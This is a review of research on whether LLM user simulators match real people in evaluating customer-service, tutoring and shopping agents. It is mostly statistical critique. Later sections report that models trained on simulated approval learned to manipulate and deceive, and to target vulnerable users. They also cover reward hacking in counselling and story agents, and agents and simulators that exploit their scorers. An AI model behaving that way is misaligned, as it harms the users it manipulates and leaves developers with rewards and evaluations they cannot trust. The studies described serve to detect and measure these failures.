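All of these success rates rest on τ-bench's automatic score, and participants often disagreed with it. They judged about 127 of the 180 conversations scored 0 (70.6 percent) to be successes, and about 104 of the 315 scored 1 (33 percent) to be failures or only partial successes. Participants therefore disagreed with the score on nearly half of all conversations, although the overall success rate by their judgment, about 68 percent, was close to the 63.6 percent from the automatic score. Their ratings of efficiency, human-likeness and overall quality were almost the same whether a conversation scored 0 or 1.

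Some of this disagreement comes from the survey. It asked whether the agent had completed the task, told participants to consider whether their goal was fully achieved, and offered five answers: no, because of a policy that the agent clearly explained; no, the task failed; partially; yes; and fully, beyond expectations. If a customer wants a refund that the airline's rules forbid and the agent politely refuses, the program scores the conversation 1 and the participant chooses the first "no", and both are right. Of the conversations where participants gave that answer, 81 percent had scored 1. These cases are part of the 33 percent, but they aren't really disputes about what happened.

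The 70.6 percent includes cases where the answer key is wrong and the participant is right, and cases where the participant is wrong. The original τ-bench has many known errors, especially among the airline tasks. Participants could misjudge the outcome because they saw some traces of the agent's tool calls but not the correct final state of the database, and no real order would arrive to reveal a mistake. If an agent made a wrong change and confirmed it, the conversation would look successful to them. Zhou and colleagues don't say how many of the disputed conversations belong to each kind. If most are errors in the key, the true success rate with people is well above 63.6 percent. The errors affect the comparison between people and simulators less, because both faced the same faulty tasks.

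Replacing the program's score with the simulated customer's opinion would not solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 fill in the same survey as the participants for the same conversations. Compared with the participants, GPT-5.1 rated the agent higher by 55 percent of the scale on human-likeness and by 18 percent on overall performance, but it was slightly stricter about whether the task was done.

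### Eighteen shop tasks in four countries

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first changed only the simulator, keeping GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's 115 shop tasks while four models took turns as the customer. The agent succeeded 67.0 percent of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 67.8 percent with GPT-4o, 71.3 percent with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Repeated runs with one simulator typically varied by one to three and a half points, so the nine-point spread is probably not all chance, and the score a developer reports for an agent probably depends in part on which model played the customer.

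The researchers needed fewer tasks for the human part of the study, so they ran every shop task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then picked three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five. Participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each attempted four of these 18 tasks. One of the 18 is a version of the Rossi exchange that replaces his name with "User b63" and omits the description of him as detail-oriented.

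The agent succeeded 45.2 percent of the time with US participants, about five points below its simulated success rate on the same 18 tasks. That simulated rate is exactly 50.0 percent because of how the researchers chose the tasks. The 67.0 to 75.9 percent above is not comparable because it covers all 115 tasks, which are easier on average.

Seshadri and colleagues put more weight on how the results varied with task difficulty. On the three hardest tasks, which the agent had always failed with the simulator, it succeeded with 30.8 percent of US participants. On the tasks it had solved in three of five simulator runs, it succeeded with only 39.0 percent. They conclude that simulated users make hard tasks look too hard and moderate tasks look too easy, and report a calibration error of 15.1 points.

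The finding about hard tasks is less reliable than it looks, because five runs measure difficulty imprecisely. A task that the agent solves 20 percent of the time will fail all five runs about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33) and be counted as a "0 percent" task, though its chance of success on the next run is still 20 percent. This is regression to the mean, in which things selected for an extreme result tend to be less extreme when measured again.

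If every true success rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally common among tasks, a task with k successes in five runs has an expected success rate of (k + 1)/7. The tasks with no successes would then succeed about 14 percent of the time if the same simulator tried them again, so nearly half of the apparent 31-point error would disappear just from rerunning the simulator. Under the same assumption, a simulator that behaved exactly like people would still show a calibration error of 8.6 points in this design. The simulator still overestimates success on moderate tasks, where the formula gives 57 percent and people managed 39, but there are only three such tasks, and one unusual task could account for much of the difference.

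Seshadri and colleagues added a line to the simulator's prompt telling it to be less polite, reran the 18 tasks and re-sorted them by difficulty. Eleven tasks moved to a different difficulty level, although overall success fell only from 50.0 to 46.7 percent. They take this as a sign that difficulty is sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Under the equal-likelihood assumption, though, about 11 tasks would also move in a rerun with an unchanged prompt.

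This largely explains why the two studies seem to disagree. Zhou and colleagues describe simulators as an "easy mode" for agents, while Seshadri and colleagues warn that simulators underestimate agents on the hardest tasks. In both studies the agent did better overall with the typical general-purpose simulator than with people. The result reversed on hard tasks only in Seshadri and colleagues' study, which sorted tasks by the same five runs it was checking. Zhou and colleagues sorted theirs by an average over 31 simulators, so one simulator's bad luck hardly affects which group a task falls into. The studies also used different agents, GPT-4o in one and the much stronger GPT-5.2 in the other, and a stronger agent may cope differently with awkward customers.

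Regression to the mean can't explain the most worrying result in *Lost in Simulation*, because it compares two groups of real people. The US participants described themselves as either white speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The agent succeeded 50.6 percent of the time with the first group and 39.4 percent with the second. The difference remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was 8 points among participants aged 18 to 34 and 19 points among those over 55, although the oldest group included only 22 AAVE speakers. The agent also took the right action with the wrong details more often for AAVE speakers, in 39.0 percent of their conversations against 25.2 percent. The study can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between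 the two groups. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the differences between countries were small enough to be chance.

For these tasks the simulator gives a single figure, 50.0 percent, which is almost exactly right for one group of Americans and more than ten points too high for the other. A company that checked its simulator against mostly white participants could find it accurate and still overlook the customers its agent serves worst.

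### Nine assistants instead of one

People talked to a single agent in each of the τ-bench studies, so neither study can show whether simulators rank agents correctly. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on this because its participants talked to nine. The researchers paid 107 crowd workers to work on mathematics problems with an AI tutor or to write emails, stories and blog posts with an AI assistant, and collected 909 conversations. The workers rated each conversation from 1 to 10. The researchers then had GPT-4o play the worker in the same tasks with the same assistants, and another copy of GPT-4o rate the results.

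Their main measure is the rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. For the nine tutors, a simple simulator that reasoned before each message reached 0.97, so it put them in almost the same order as people did. For the writing assistants it reached only 0.22, probably because people rated seven of the nine between 8.45 and 8.82. The order of those seven is mostly noise, which a simulator can't be expected to reproduce. Ordinary correlation, which also counts the size of the differences, was 0.92 for the writing assistants because the simulator correctly rated the two weak ones lower.

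Dou and colleagues' main result is that the simulators improve when they get a profile of the user. Across 27 groups, formed by splitting each assistant's conversations by difficulty or type of document, the correlation for tutoring rose from 0.61 to 0.77. However, GPT-4o had extracted each profile from the same conversation that the simulator then replayed. If a worker grew short-tempered with a bad tutor, the profile could record short temper as a trait, and the simulated worker would then be short-tempered with the same tutor. Some of the improvement may therefore come from information about how the original conversation went. With profiles, the simulators ranked the nine tutors no better than without them, at a correlation of 0.88.

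Ratings are not strictly outcomes, however. For tutoring, the outcome was whether the worker ended up with the right answer. Dou and colleagues later used their best simulator to test 18 assistants, six of which can be compared directly with the human results.

| Tutor | Rating, people | Rating, simulation | Right answers, people | Right answers, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.20 | 8.66 | 66% | 76% |
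| GPT-4 Turbo | 7.98 | 8.60 | 65% | 84% |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.56 | 8.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 7.20 | 8.08 | 70% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.70 | 6.48 | 50% | 46% |
| Phi-3 medium | 5.67 | 6.35 | 79% | 51% |

The ratings put the six tutors in the same order with real people and with the simulated student, but the rank correlation between the shares of right answers in the two settings is about zero. Much of that is noise, because each percentage comes from about 50 conversations and people chose their own problems. The result for Phi-3 medium is probably more than noise. People liked it least but got the most right answers with it. Dou and colleagues had discarded the conversations in which a tutor gave away the solution in its first message, which the Phi-3 models did most often, but Phi-3 medium may also have given away solutions later in the remaining conversations. The simulated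 student was GPT-4o, which could probably solve many of the problems unaided, and it benefited much less from this tutor.

A simulator can also favor one agent without quality tests detecting it. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, a separate group, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), told simulated users to excuse one agent's errors and praise it more warmly, which changed the agents' scores and ranking. They then applied the tests of simulator quality from three earlier studies, including *SimulatorArena*, and none detected the bias. They also compared six simulators on 351 sessions of real work. The one from *SimulatorArena* agreed best with the reference ranking of agents, but a different one behaved most like the original users.

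### Digital twins of forty shoppers

Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, studied a commercial product instead of a benchmark. They asked 40 people to shop with Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, for things like a monitor or an outfit for a summer wedding. They then built a "digital twin" of each person from a long survey about habits and personality, and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet play each twin and do the same shopping on the same site.

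They report that the twins matched their humans on whether to buy, with an F1 score (a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.9. But all the people put something in the cart, as did the twins in 76 of 80 sessions, so the agreement shows only that both followed the instructions. A program that always bought would have scored at least as well.

At the other extreme, twin and human chose the same product in 1.3 percent of cases, which may be no worse than the agreement between two people. About 20 people did each task, and 23 percent of the human choices duplicated someone else's. If the duplicates came in pairs, two people picked at random would agree only a little over 1 percent of the time. Twins that match their humans no better than strangers do are poor models of individuals, but they could still represent the group fairly well.

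The twins also differed from people as a group, which matters more for a shop. Forty-five percent of their choices were duplicates, about twice the human rate, so a seller who used them to predict demand would expect it to concentrate on too few products. The twins also clicked on more recommended products before deciding (1.9 against 1.2) and rarely complained, while several people described Rufus getting their gender wrong or showing them too few options.

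### What a paid role-player can stand for

Role-players are good evidence of how people write and make mistakes. They type three words where a model would write three sentences, misremember an order, and say "no" without explaining. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with the simulator and judged who was at fault. With people, the customer alone was to blame in 62.2 percent of the failures and the agent alone in 24.5 percent. With the simulator, the figures were 40.0 and 48.9 percent. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would put too much effort into fixing the agent's own errors and too little into helping it recover from the customer's.

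But some of those customer errors come from the role-play. A participant playing a τ-bench customer works from a page of instructions, with conditions and fallbacks, written for a language model. The participant may overlook the second item on the page by misreading, but a real customer with a broken thermostat doesn't forget about it that way. Real customers also know what they ordered, roughly when, and which of their email addresses they used. In these respects, they may be easier for an agent to deal with than role-players.

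Real customers may be harder to serve in other respects. Nobody in these studies stood to lose money if the agent canceled the wrong flight, and the shoppers who put an $800 chair in the cart weren't going to pay for it. Participants had agreed to spend half an hour on the task and were paid for finishing, so few had a reason to give up, lie about when a parcel arrived, or demand a manager. The benchmark's designers had also made sure that each request had exactly one right answer, whereas real customers' requests sometimes have none or change halfway through.

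The human success rates of 63.6 and 45.2 percent are therefore estimates for paid role-players, and it is unknown whether real customers would score higher or lower. The comparison between simulators and role-players is more reliable, because both work from the same page of instructions. Its weakness is that a simulator could match role-players perfectly by learning to misread instructions.

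## Comparisons of simulators with recorded human conversations

Many recorded conversations come from people with a purpose of their own, such as a pupil stuck on a maths problem, rather than from paid role-players working from a script. Researchers compare simulators with these recordings in two ways. In next-turn prediction, they give the simulator everything before one of the person's messages and compare the message it writes with the person's. In a replay, they give the simulator the person's goal, let it hold a whole conversation with an assistant, and compare that conversation with the original.

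Researchers can compare single messages or large groups of conversations. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) lists group statistics used since the 2000s, such as the average number of turns, the share of requested details that the user supplies, and the success rate. Group comparisons need a baseline because two groups of people also differ from each other. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) builds this baseline by matching each real conversation with a different user's conversation about a similar goal.

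Next-turn prediction gives the simulator a recorded human history at every step. Because the simulator never continues from its own earlier messages, the accumulating errors described by the simulation lemma don't appear. The histories also come only from conversations with the agent people were using. A simulator that does well resembles people when they talk to that agent, but this is little evidence of its interventional fidelity.

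Researchers can replay a recorded conversation with a new agent, but they then have no human reply to compare with the simulated user's. Zhou and colleagues used two agents to replay a session in which a real user had asked for a YouTube channel's name, logo, description and banner. The image tool failed for both agents. One still delivered files and the other supplied only prompts, yet the same simulated user gave both similarly positive feedback. A score based on the simulated user's messages couldn't distinguish the two agents, however human those messages looked.

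### Pupils with a maths tutor

Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, applied next-turn prediction to 1,911 chats from Eedi, an online learning platform where trained human tutors help middle-school students with multiple-choice maths problems. They fine-tuned small Llama models on some of the chats, prompted larger OpenAI models to play the student, and compared the models on 382 chats kept for testing. One prompted version, the "oracle", received a summary of the student's behaviour in the conversation it had to reproduce.

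| Measure | What it compares | GPT-4.1, prompted | Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | GPT-4.1, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of move | Whether both messages are, say, an answer, a question or off-topic chat | 50.0% | 66.7% | 51.0% |
| Correctness | Whether both are right or both wrong, if the tutor asked something | 59.3% | 56.7% | 67.6% |
| Same error | Whether the simulator makes the student's mistake, if the student made one | 2.2% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
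| Change in knowledge | How each message shifts an estimate of the student's skills | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Meaning | Similarity of the two messages' content | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Wording | Overlap in word sequences | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Tutor's reply | How well the simulated message leads to what the tutor really wrote next | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

To track the change in knowledge, a separate model uses the conversation so far to estimate how well the student has mastered each skill the problem needs. The measure sorts the changes in these estimates into five bands and gives full marks when the changes for the real and simulated messages fall in the same band. It compares what the two messages suggest about a student, so a high score doesn't mean that the simulated student learned anything.

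The prompted model matches the student's type of move half the time and the fine-tuned one two thirds of the time, but the prompted model does no worse at matching whether the student's answer is correct. Scarlatos and colleagues explain that prompted models mostly give right answers, as students do. If students answer 70 percent of a tutor's questions correctly, a simulator that is always right matches them 70 percent of the time. One that is right 70 percent of the time, at random, matches them only 58 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), although it is the better model of the students. The second simulator is much safer for measuring outcomes, because the first would give every tutor a perfect score.

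The fine-tuned models' mix of right and wrong answers was much closer to that of real students. But no simulator without the oracle's summary reproduced the student's actual error in more than 8.2 percent of cases, and even with the summary, GPT-4.1 reproduced fewer than one error in five. This is a severe test, since another real student would often make a different mistake too, and Scarlatos and colleagues say that nobody knows the highest score a simulator could reach. A tutor in training might need only simulated students who make common mistakes about as often as real ones do, which this test doesn't measure.

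Three people with maths teaching experience graded 190 turns by hand and ranked the methods in mostly the same order. By their labels, the type of move matched the recorded one in 79 percent of the best fine-tuned model's messages and 61 percent of the prompted model's. But they labelled between 71 and 83 percent of turns as attempts at an answer, so a simulator that always attempted an answer would probably have done about as well as the fine-tuned one.

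Real students wrote 4.1 words per message on average. GPT-4.1 wrote 10.9 even with a similar real chat as an example, and the best fine-tuned model wrote only 2.3. When a tutor asked whether one student was happy to enter an answer, the student typed "yes", a fine-tuned model wrote "yes thank you", and a prompted model wrote a punctuated sentence naming the option it would enter. All the simulators sounded much the same from one student to the next, while some real students were talkative and others seemed helpless throughout.

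### A simulator for each student

In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to capture those individual differences. They trained a small language model on the pooled records of many students in one subject, then trained a separate copy on each student's own records. They made 60 simulators, one each for 30 chess players, 15 people learning to write English and 15 maths students.

The chess simulators predicted the player's actual move 51.5 percent of the time. Maia2, a program built to predict the moves of human players at a given rating, was correct 45.4 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4, prompted with the player's history, was correct 23.2 percent of the time. In maths, the simulators picked the student's actual answer from four options 63.8 percent of the time, a small lead over GPT-5.4's 61.2 percent on about 990 answers.

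Yang and colleagues also measured how a simulated student responds to teaching. The simulator sees the student's wrong answer and a tutor's advice, then answers again. In chess it reached the corrected move 90.7 percent of the time, against 71.9 percent for GPT-5.4. The corrected move is the one a chess engine recommends. A language model wrote the chess and maths advice for the study, so no player had read it and the simulator's answers couldn't be compared with a real player's. A simulated student that always took the advice would score 100 percent, but real students are probably much harder to teach. Yang and colleagues reply, correctly, that a simulator that ignores advice is useless for training a tutor, but the most teachable simulator isn't necessarily the most accurate one.

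They then used a chess simulator, the one trained on pooled records, to train a tutor. The tutor sees a player's recorded mistake and writes advice, the simulated player chooses a new move, and the reward depends on how much better the engine rates that move:

tanh(Δ / 500),

where Δ is the improvement in hundredths of a pawn, limited to 1,500 either way. An improvement worth two and a half pawns earns 0.46, and one worth ten pawns earns 0.96. The same reward with GPT-5.4 as the simulated player trained a second tutor, and a third had no reinforcement learning. Eight competitive chess players rated the tutors' advice without knowing which tutor had written it.

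| Tutor | Advice without a seriously misleading error | Quality of guidance (1–5) | Fit to a student who prefers questions (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| Trained with GPT-5.4 as the player | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| Trained with StudentSim as the player | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

Much of the StudentSim tutor's lead comes from two extra factors in its reward, which GPT-5.4's lacked, rather than from the simulated player. One reduced the reward when the advice misdescribed the board, and the other when it strayed from teaching by questions. The first and last columns measure almost exactly these two things. Yang and colleagues count the factors as a benefit of the simulator because both use its internal states, which GPT-5.4 doesn't expose. But a developer could train similar checks on another open model and add them to GPT-5.4's reward. The quality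 of guidance is the fairest column for comparing the simulated players, and there the StudentSim tutor leads the GPT-5.4 tutor by 0.23 points out of five. The raters judged the advice and didn't measure whether anyone played better after reading it.

### Shoppers with a good and a bad assistant

Google's ConvApparel study avoids the main limit of recordings. Meshi and colleagues randomly assigned 897 participants' shopping tasks to a helpful recommender or a confusing one, with one task in five going to the confusing one. Participants didn't know there were two recommenders. After each task, they reviewed the conversation and reported how they had felt at every turn. Because assignment was random, the difference in their reactions is an effect of the recommender.

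Average frustration rose from 0.06 with the helpful recommender to 0.16 with the confusing one, and satisfaction fell from 0.38 to 0.23. Acceptance of a recommended item, the closest measure in the study to an outcome, fell by 10.8 percent, which could have been due to chance. The study therefore shows a clear effect on people's mood that simulators can be tested against, but no clear effect on acceptance.

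The fine-tuned simulator reproduced the change in mood, and so did a general model given the three most similar recorded conversations as examples at each turn. A simulator with only written instructions stayed polite and patient, although its instructions told it to quit if it became too annoyed.

A language model scored the simulators' mood from the transcripts, and its scores correlated at only about 0.17 with participants' self-reported satisfaction. Human readers' scores correlated at 0.16 with the self-reports but at 0.58 with the model's scores. The simulators may therefore match how annoyed people seem in writing without matching how annoyed they are. This matters when developers use a transcript-based satisfaction score as an outcome reward.

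Whether a classifier can tell simulated conversations from human ones also depends on which simulators it was trained to detect. The classifier that detected simulated conversations 99 percent of the time was trained on examples from all three simulators. When Meshi and colleagues trained one only on the purely prompted simulator, it classified 96 percent of the fine-tuned simulator's conversations as human.

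### Politeness, length and borrowed profiles

Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) found in *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* that simulated users were much easier to please than people. They recorded 2,124 conversations in which 146 people planned trips, meals, gifts and courses of study with AI assistants, and had a language model play the user in another 1,856.

| | People | Simulated users |
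|---|---|---|
| Turns per conversation | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Length of a user's message, in tokens (word pieces) | 37 | 178 |
| Polite in tone | 4.7% | 99.8% |
| Positive feedback only | 25.1% | 99.6% |
| Promised to follow the advice | 13.6% | 95.6% |
| Own rating of practical usefulness (0–2) | 1.57 | 2.00 |

The last row is a problem for any score based on the simulated user's opinion. The average before rounding is 1.997 out of 2, so a better assistant has almost no room to score higher. The comparison is imperfect, though, because people talked to assistants from several companies while the simulated users talked only to OpenAI's, and because the assistants' replies were more than twice as long in the human conversations.

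Some simulators write shorter messages than real people. In WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, users averaged 113 words per message, and many of them probably paste in documents. Tennenholtz and colleagues found that their prompted simulators wrote 68 to 92 words per message but continued for up to 8.6 turns, compared with 4.3 for people. An instruction to write shorter messages would make a simulated trip planner more realistic but a simulated WildChat user less realistic.

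Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *RealUserSim*, therefore copied habits from individual users. GPT-4o read the conversations of 7,275 WildChat users and wrote a profile of each. A profile contained up to 15 instructions, such as using "hmm" to show hesitation, with examples in the user's own words. The researchers then replayed 600 real conversations with GPT-4o as the user, with and without the profile, and had another copy of GPT-4o judge whether each replay matched the original in five respects. They removed from the profiles any example taken from the conversation being replayed.

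Profiles raised the average match rate across the five respects from 24.2 to 45.3 percent. Technical knowledge matched 93 percent of the time with or without profiles, which inflated the plain simulator's average. In the other four respects (mood, style, the way users give information, and pacing), the average rose from 7 to 33 percent. GPT-4o still had trouble writing messily, even when told to.

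Zhu and colleagues then gave randomly chosen profiles to the simulated customers in τ-bench, using six models as the customer. The average success rate of the agent, GPT-4.1, fell from 48.3 to 45.1 percent on the airline tasks and from 68.4 to 64.9 percent on the retail tasks. Individual results ranged from a fall of 15.5 points to a rise of 7.3. A rough calculation from this spread gives standard errors of about 2.5 and 3 points for the two average falls, so either could be due to chance. The largest fall occurred with a customer model that, according to Zhu and colleagues, ignored the instructions containing the profile, so realistic style is unlikely to have caused it.

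The failed conversations are more informative than the averages. One simulated customer was supposed to cancel two named reservations but, given a terse profile, wrote only that the agent should cancel those "as listed". The agent canceled four, though it should arguably have asked which ones. Another, whose profile had it write in capitals, demanded a refund when the script called for compensation, and the agent took this as a request to cancel. A third was supposed to insist on a refund five times, but with a hesitant, agreeable profile it abandoned the script and accepted a cancellation at the first offer. Zhu and colleagues call the profiles a realistic stress test, but they didn't test people on the same tasks, so they can't show that the lower success rates are closer to those with real customers.

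Removing the original benchmark's emotional instructions made a bigger difference in the shop, where success rose with all six simulators, by 7 points on average. When told to be "extremely distraught", Llama 3 wrote sobs and stage directions, while GPT-4o calmly stated that it was upset. A benchmark score can therefore depend on how dramatically the simulator acts out an emotional instruction.

### Simulators trained to pass as human

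Instead of describing human habits to a model, developers can reward it for seeming human. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a judge model sees a person's earlier messages and two possible replies, one real and one simulated. It gives a score s from 1 to 7, where 7 means that the simulated reply looks much more like the person's. The simulator's reward is

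(min(s, 5) − 1) / 6.

If the judge can't tell the replies apart, s is 4 and the reward is 0.5. s is capped at 5 because, in early experiments, the simulator learned to write replies that the judge rated as more human than the real person's.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues then recruited 360 people to pick the real reply from pairs of one real and one simulated reply. In chats with AI assistants, they chose the trained simulator's reply 57 percent of the time, up from 49 percent before this training. On posts from the forum site Reddit, they chose it 50 percent of the time, up from 41 percent. People would choose a perfect imitation 50 percent of the time, so in the assistant chats the simulator seems to fit people's idea of a human message slightly better than real messages do.

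The simulator in that study had 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. GPT-5 and a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters scored little better than the same small model before any training, because their replies were long and hedged. Scarlatos and colleagues' simulated students, which had 3 billion parameters, likewise beat prompted GPT-4.1 on most measures, and Zhou and colleagues found no reliable link between general ability and realism among their 31 simulators. Again, this is probably because the general models were trained to be helpful assistants. *Flipping the Dialogue*, which introduced the simulator UserLM-8B, goes further and reports that better assistants make worse simulators.

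That claim is too strong as a general rule. GPT-5.4 predicted students' answers better than GPT-4o in all three StudentSim subjects. In *MIMESIS* (2026), a trained simulator with 9 billion parameters scored 94.0 on Zhu and colleagues' test of likeness, but Claude Opus 5, a general model, came second with 80.6.

Realism is difficult to achieve partly because improving a simulator on one measure can worsen it on another. Scarlatos and colleagues trained a simulated student on one measure at a time. Training on correctness raised correctness from 55 to 59 percent but lowered the match in meaning, and training on meaning lowered correctness to 54 percent. These differences come from about 76 chats and could partly be noise. The conflict is clearer in the Reddit experiment, where GPT-5 wrote so much that it covered much of what the real person had written, but the length also revealed that it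 was a model. In Zhu and colleagues' replays, profiles improved the style of simulated technology users but lowered the match in technical knowledge from 99 to 89 percent, because a profile describes a person's average expertise, not what they knew about that day's problem.

The conflict between sounding human and sticking to the task does the most damage to outcome scores. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) counted a simulated conversation as natural if at least one of three detectors classified it as human. GPT-5.6-Sol conveyed its instructions well, but only 10.2 percent of its conversations counted as natural. Earlier fine-tuned simulators sounded more natural but often ended the conversation before conveying all their instructions, which an automatic check would count as the agent's failure.

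Gul and colleagues trained their simulator, UserLM-2.0, with rewards for both conveying its instructions and sounding natural. It conveyed 88.0 percent of its instructions on average and passed as natural in 71.8 percent of conversations. By a stricter standard that also requires a proper ending, 46.2 percent of its conversations were usable, compared with 14.1 percent for the best earlier simulator, by Suh and colleagues. Gul and colleagues first trained UserLM-2.0 against a fixed detector, but within 75 training steps it earned the maximum reward for naturalness by writing much longer messages and ending conversations sooner. They solved this problem by retraining the detector every 25 steps on the simulator's latest output.

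## Training experiments in which agents exploit their simulator

In simulator exploitation, an agent in training raises its score by taking advantage of the simulator's quirks instead of by gaining skill that works on people. UserLM-2.0 took advantage of its fixed detector in much the same way.

Researchers look for this exploitation with a cross-simulator test, which scores the trained agent against simulators it did not train with. If the score keeps rising with the training simulator but falls with another, the agent has learned something that works only with the first. A score that holds up with other simulators doesn't prove that the agent will succeed with people, and no experiment run wholly in simulation can, because all the simulators may share a flaw. If nine simulators all gave way too easily, the negotiator that learned to demand 9 points would score higher with each of them than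 the one that asks for 6, and still score lower with people.

### Approval as the reward

In an early experiment, Williams and Carroll (2024) used feedback from simulated users, such as a thumbs up, as the reward for training language models (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2 percent of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and target them while behaving properly with everyone else.

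Manipulating the 2 percent of users who are vulnerable raises the ratings they give and doesn't lower ratings from the other 98 percent, so training doesn't discourage it. The manipulation is also hard to spot. A developer who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36 percent chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing no vulnerable users.

The negotiator's demand for 9 points fails with people, but manipulation might well work on them. If it does, the training gain would carry over to real users, and they would be worse off. The experiment can't show whether it does, because the researchers decided which simulated users were vulnerable.

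Since then, some developers have kept rewarding agents based on opinion and tried to catch the abuses as they arise. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a counselling agent on the scores of a model that predicts which reply a clinical psychologist would prefer. The agent's reward rose throughout the 200 training steps, but its score on a separate benchmark of mental health conversations peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. By the end, about 60 percent of its replies began with "Okay", up from almost none. A second agent, which wrote short stories, used the word "galactic" in nearly all of them.

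Training the agent on multi-turn conversations with a simulated user did not prevent the problem. Adding a second language model helped. Every five steps, it read a sample of the agent's replies and wrote new penalties for habits that the reward seemed to favor. With these penalties, the counselling agent finished at 3.80. The judges were again language models, so the result shows less exploitation of one scoring model but provides little evidence about patients.

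Other developers have stopped rewarding opinion and pay the agent only for what the database contains, which no agent can flatter.

### A customer who always answers the same way

In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) rewarded agents this way and still found exploitation. They generated 20,000 service tasks in areas such as travel, retail and insurance, each with a starting database and a correct final one. After every tool call, a program counts the rows that still differ from the correct state. If four rows are wrong at the start and the agent fixes one, it earns 0.25. The agent receives a fixed penalty for each call that breaks the company's rules.

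Their experiment varied only how predictable the simulated customer was. They trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters twice, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer, and changed the customer's temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a language model picks its words. If a model answers "yes" 60 percent of the time and "yes, but" 40 percent of the time at a temperature of 1.0, it answers "yes" about 98 percent of the time at 0.1, because the ratio between the two, 1.5, is raised to the tenth power.

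The agent trained with a predictable customer (temperature 0.1) earned more reward in training, and earned it sooner, than the agent trained with a more random one. Its test scores stayed high throughout when DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer. When GPT-4.1 played the customer, the same agent's score on the shop tasks peaked around training step 600 to 700 and then dropped sharply. The other agent's scores with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved and eventually overtook those of the first. A developer who chose by training reward alone would therefore have picked the agent that ended up scoring lower with GPT-4.1.

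Zeng and colleagues think the first agent learned phrasings that drew extra hints or favorable replies out of DeepSeek-V3.2. This is plausible because the simulated customer's instructions contain what the agent needs to know. But the scores could also mean that an agent that has seen only one version of each reply copes badly with any other. Either way, the agent would probably also lack the skill it lost with GPT-4.1 when it talks to people, because their replies vary far more.

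The finding also bears on LOGIGEN's headline result. The main agent succeeded on 79.5 percent of the tasks in τ²-Bench, close to GPT-5's 80.0 percent. But Zeng and colleagues tested their agent with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer, the same model that played the customer in training, whereas GPT-4.1 played the customer for GPT-5. The advantage from using the same simulator may be small, because the main agent trained at the safer temperature of 1.0. Testing the agent with GPT-4.1 as the customer would have shown how large the advantage was.

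### Customers on a bad line

Making replies more random is a mild form of the domain randomisation that roboticists use. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, tried a harsher form, in which the agent misses part of what the customer says. After the simulated customer writes a reply, a program replaces each sentence with "[inaudible]" with a fixed probability. The customer model still sees its own full message, so it behaves like a caller who doesn't know that the line is bad. This differs from a customer being vague or unwilling to answer, but it has the advantage of leaving the customer's knowledge and goals unchanged.

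They trained small Qwen models on τ²-Bench's shop tasks and on ToolWOZ, a set of booking tasks for restaurants, hotels, trains and attractions. The table gives success rates for the 4-billion-parameter model.

| Customers in training | Shop, all heard | Shop, 40% lost | Booking, all heard | Booking, 40% lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.7% | 32.0% | 77.3% | 69.0% |
| All sentences heard | 53.9% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
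| 40% of sentences lost | 47.1% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 74.8% |
| A mix of 0, 20 and 40% lost | 51.0% | 43.1% | 86.1% | 77.8% |

Training on a bad line did not make agents better at handling one. Mixed training did slightly better when 40 percent was lost, but three training runs with identical settings differed by up to 6.1 points, so leads of two or three points mean little.

An extra instruction to ask customers to repeat themselves didn't help either. Agents asked about five times as often after a lost sentence, but their success barely changed. Bao and colleagues took 150 moments in the booking conversations where something important seemed to have been lost on the line, and continued the conversation from each one in several ways. Restoring the lost reply raised the reward by 11.0 points, asking once for a repeat raised it by 4.5, and asking after every lost sentence raised it by only 1.3.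 An audit found that 45 of the 150 moments had wrong labels. On the other 105, asking once recovered only a quarter of the loss.

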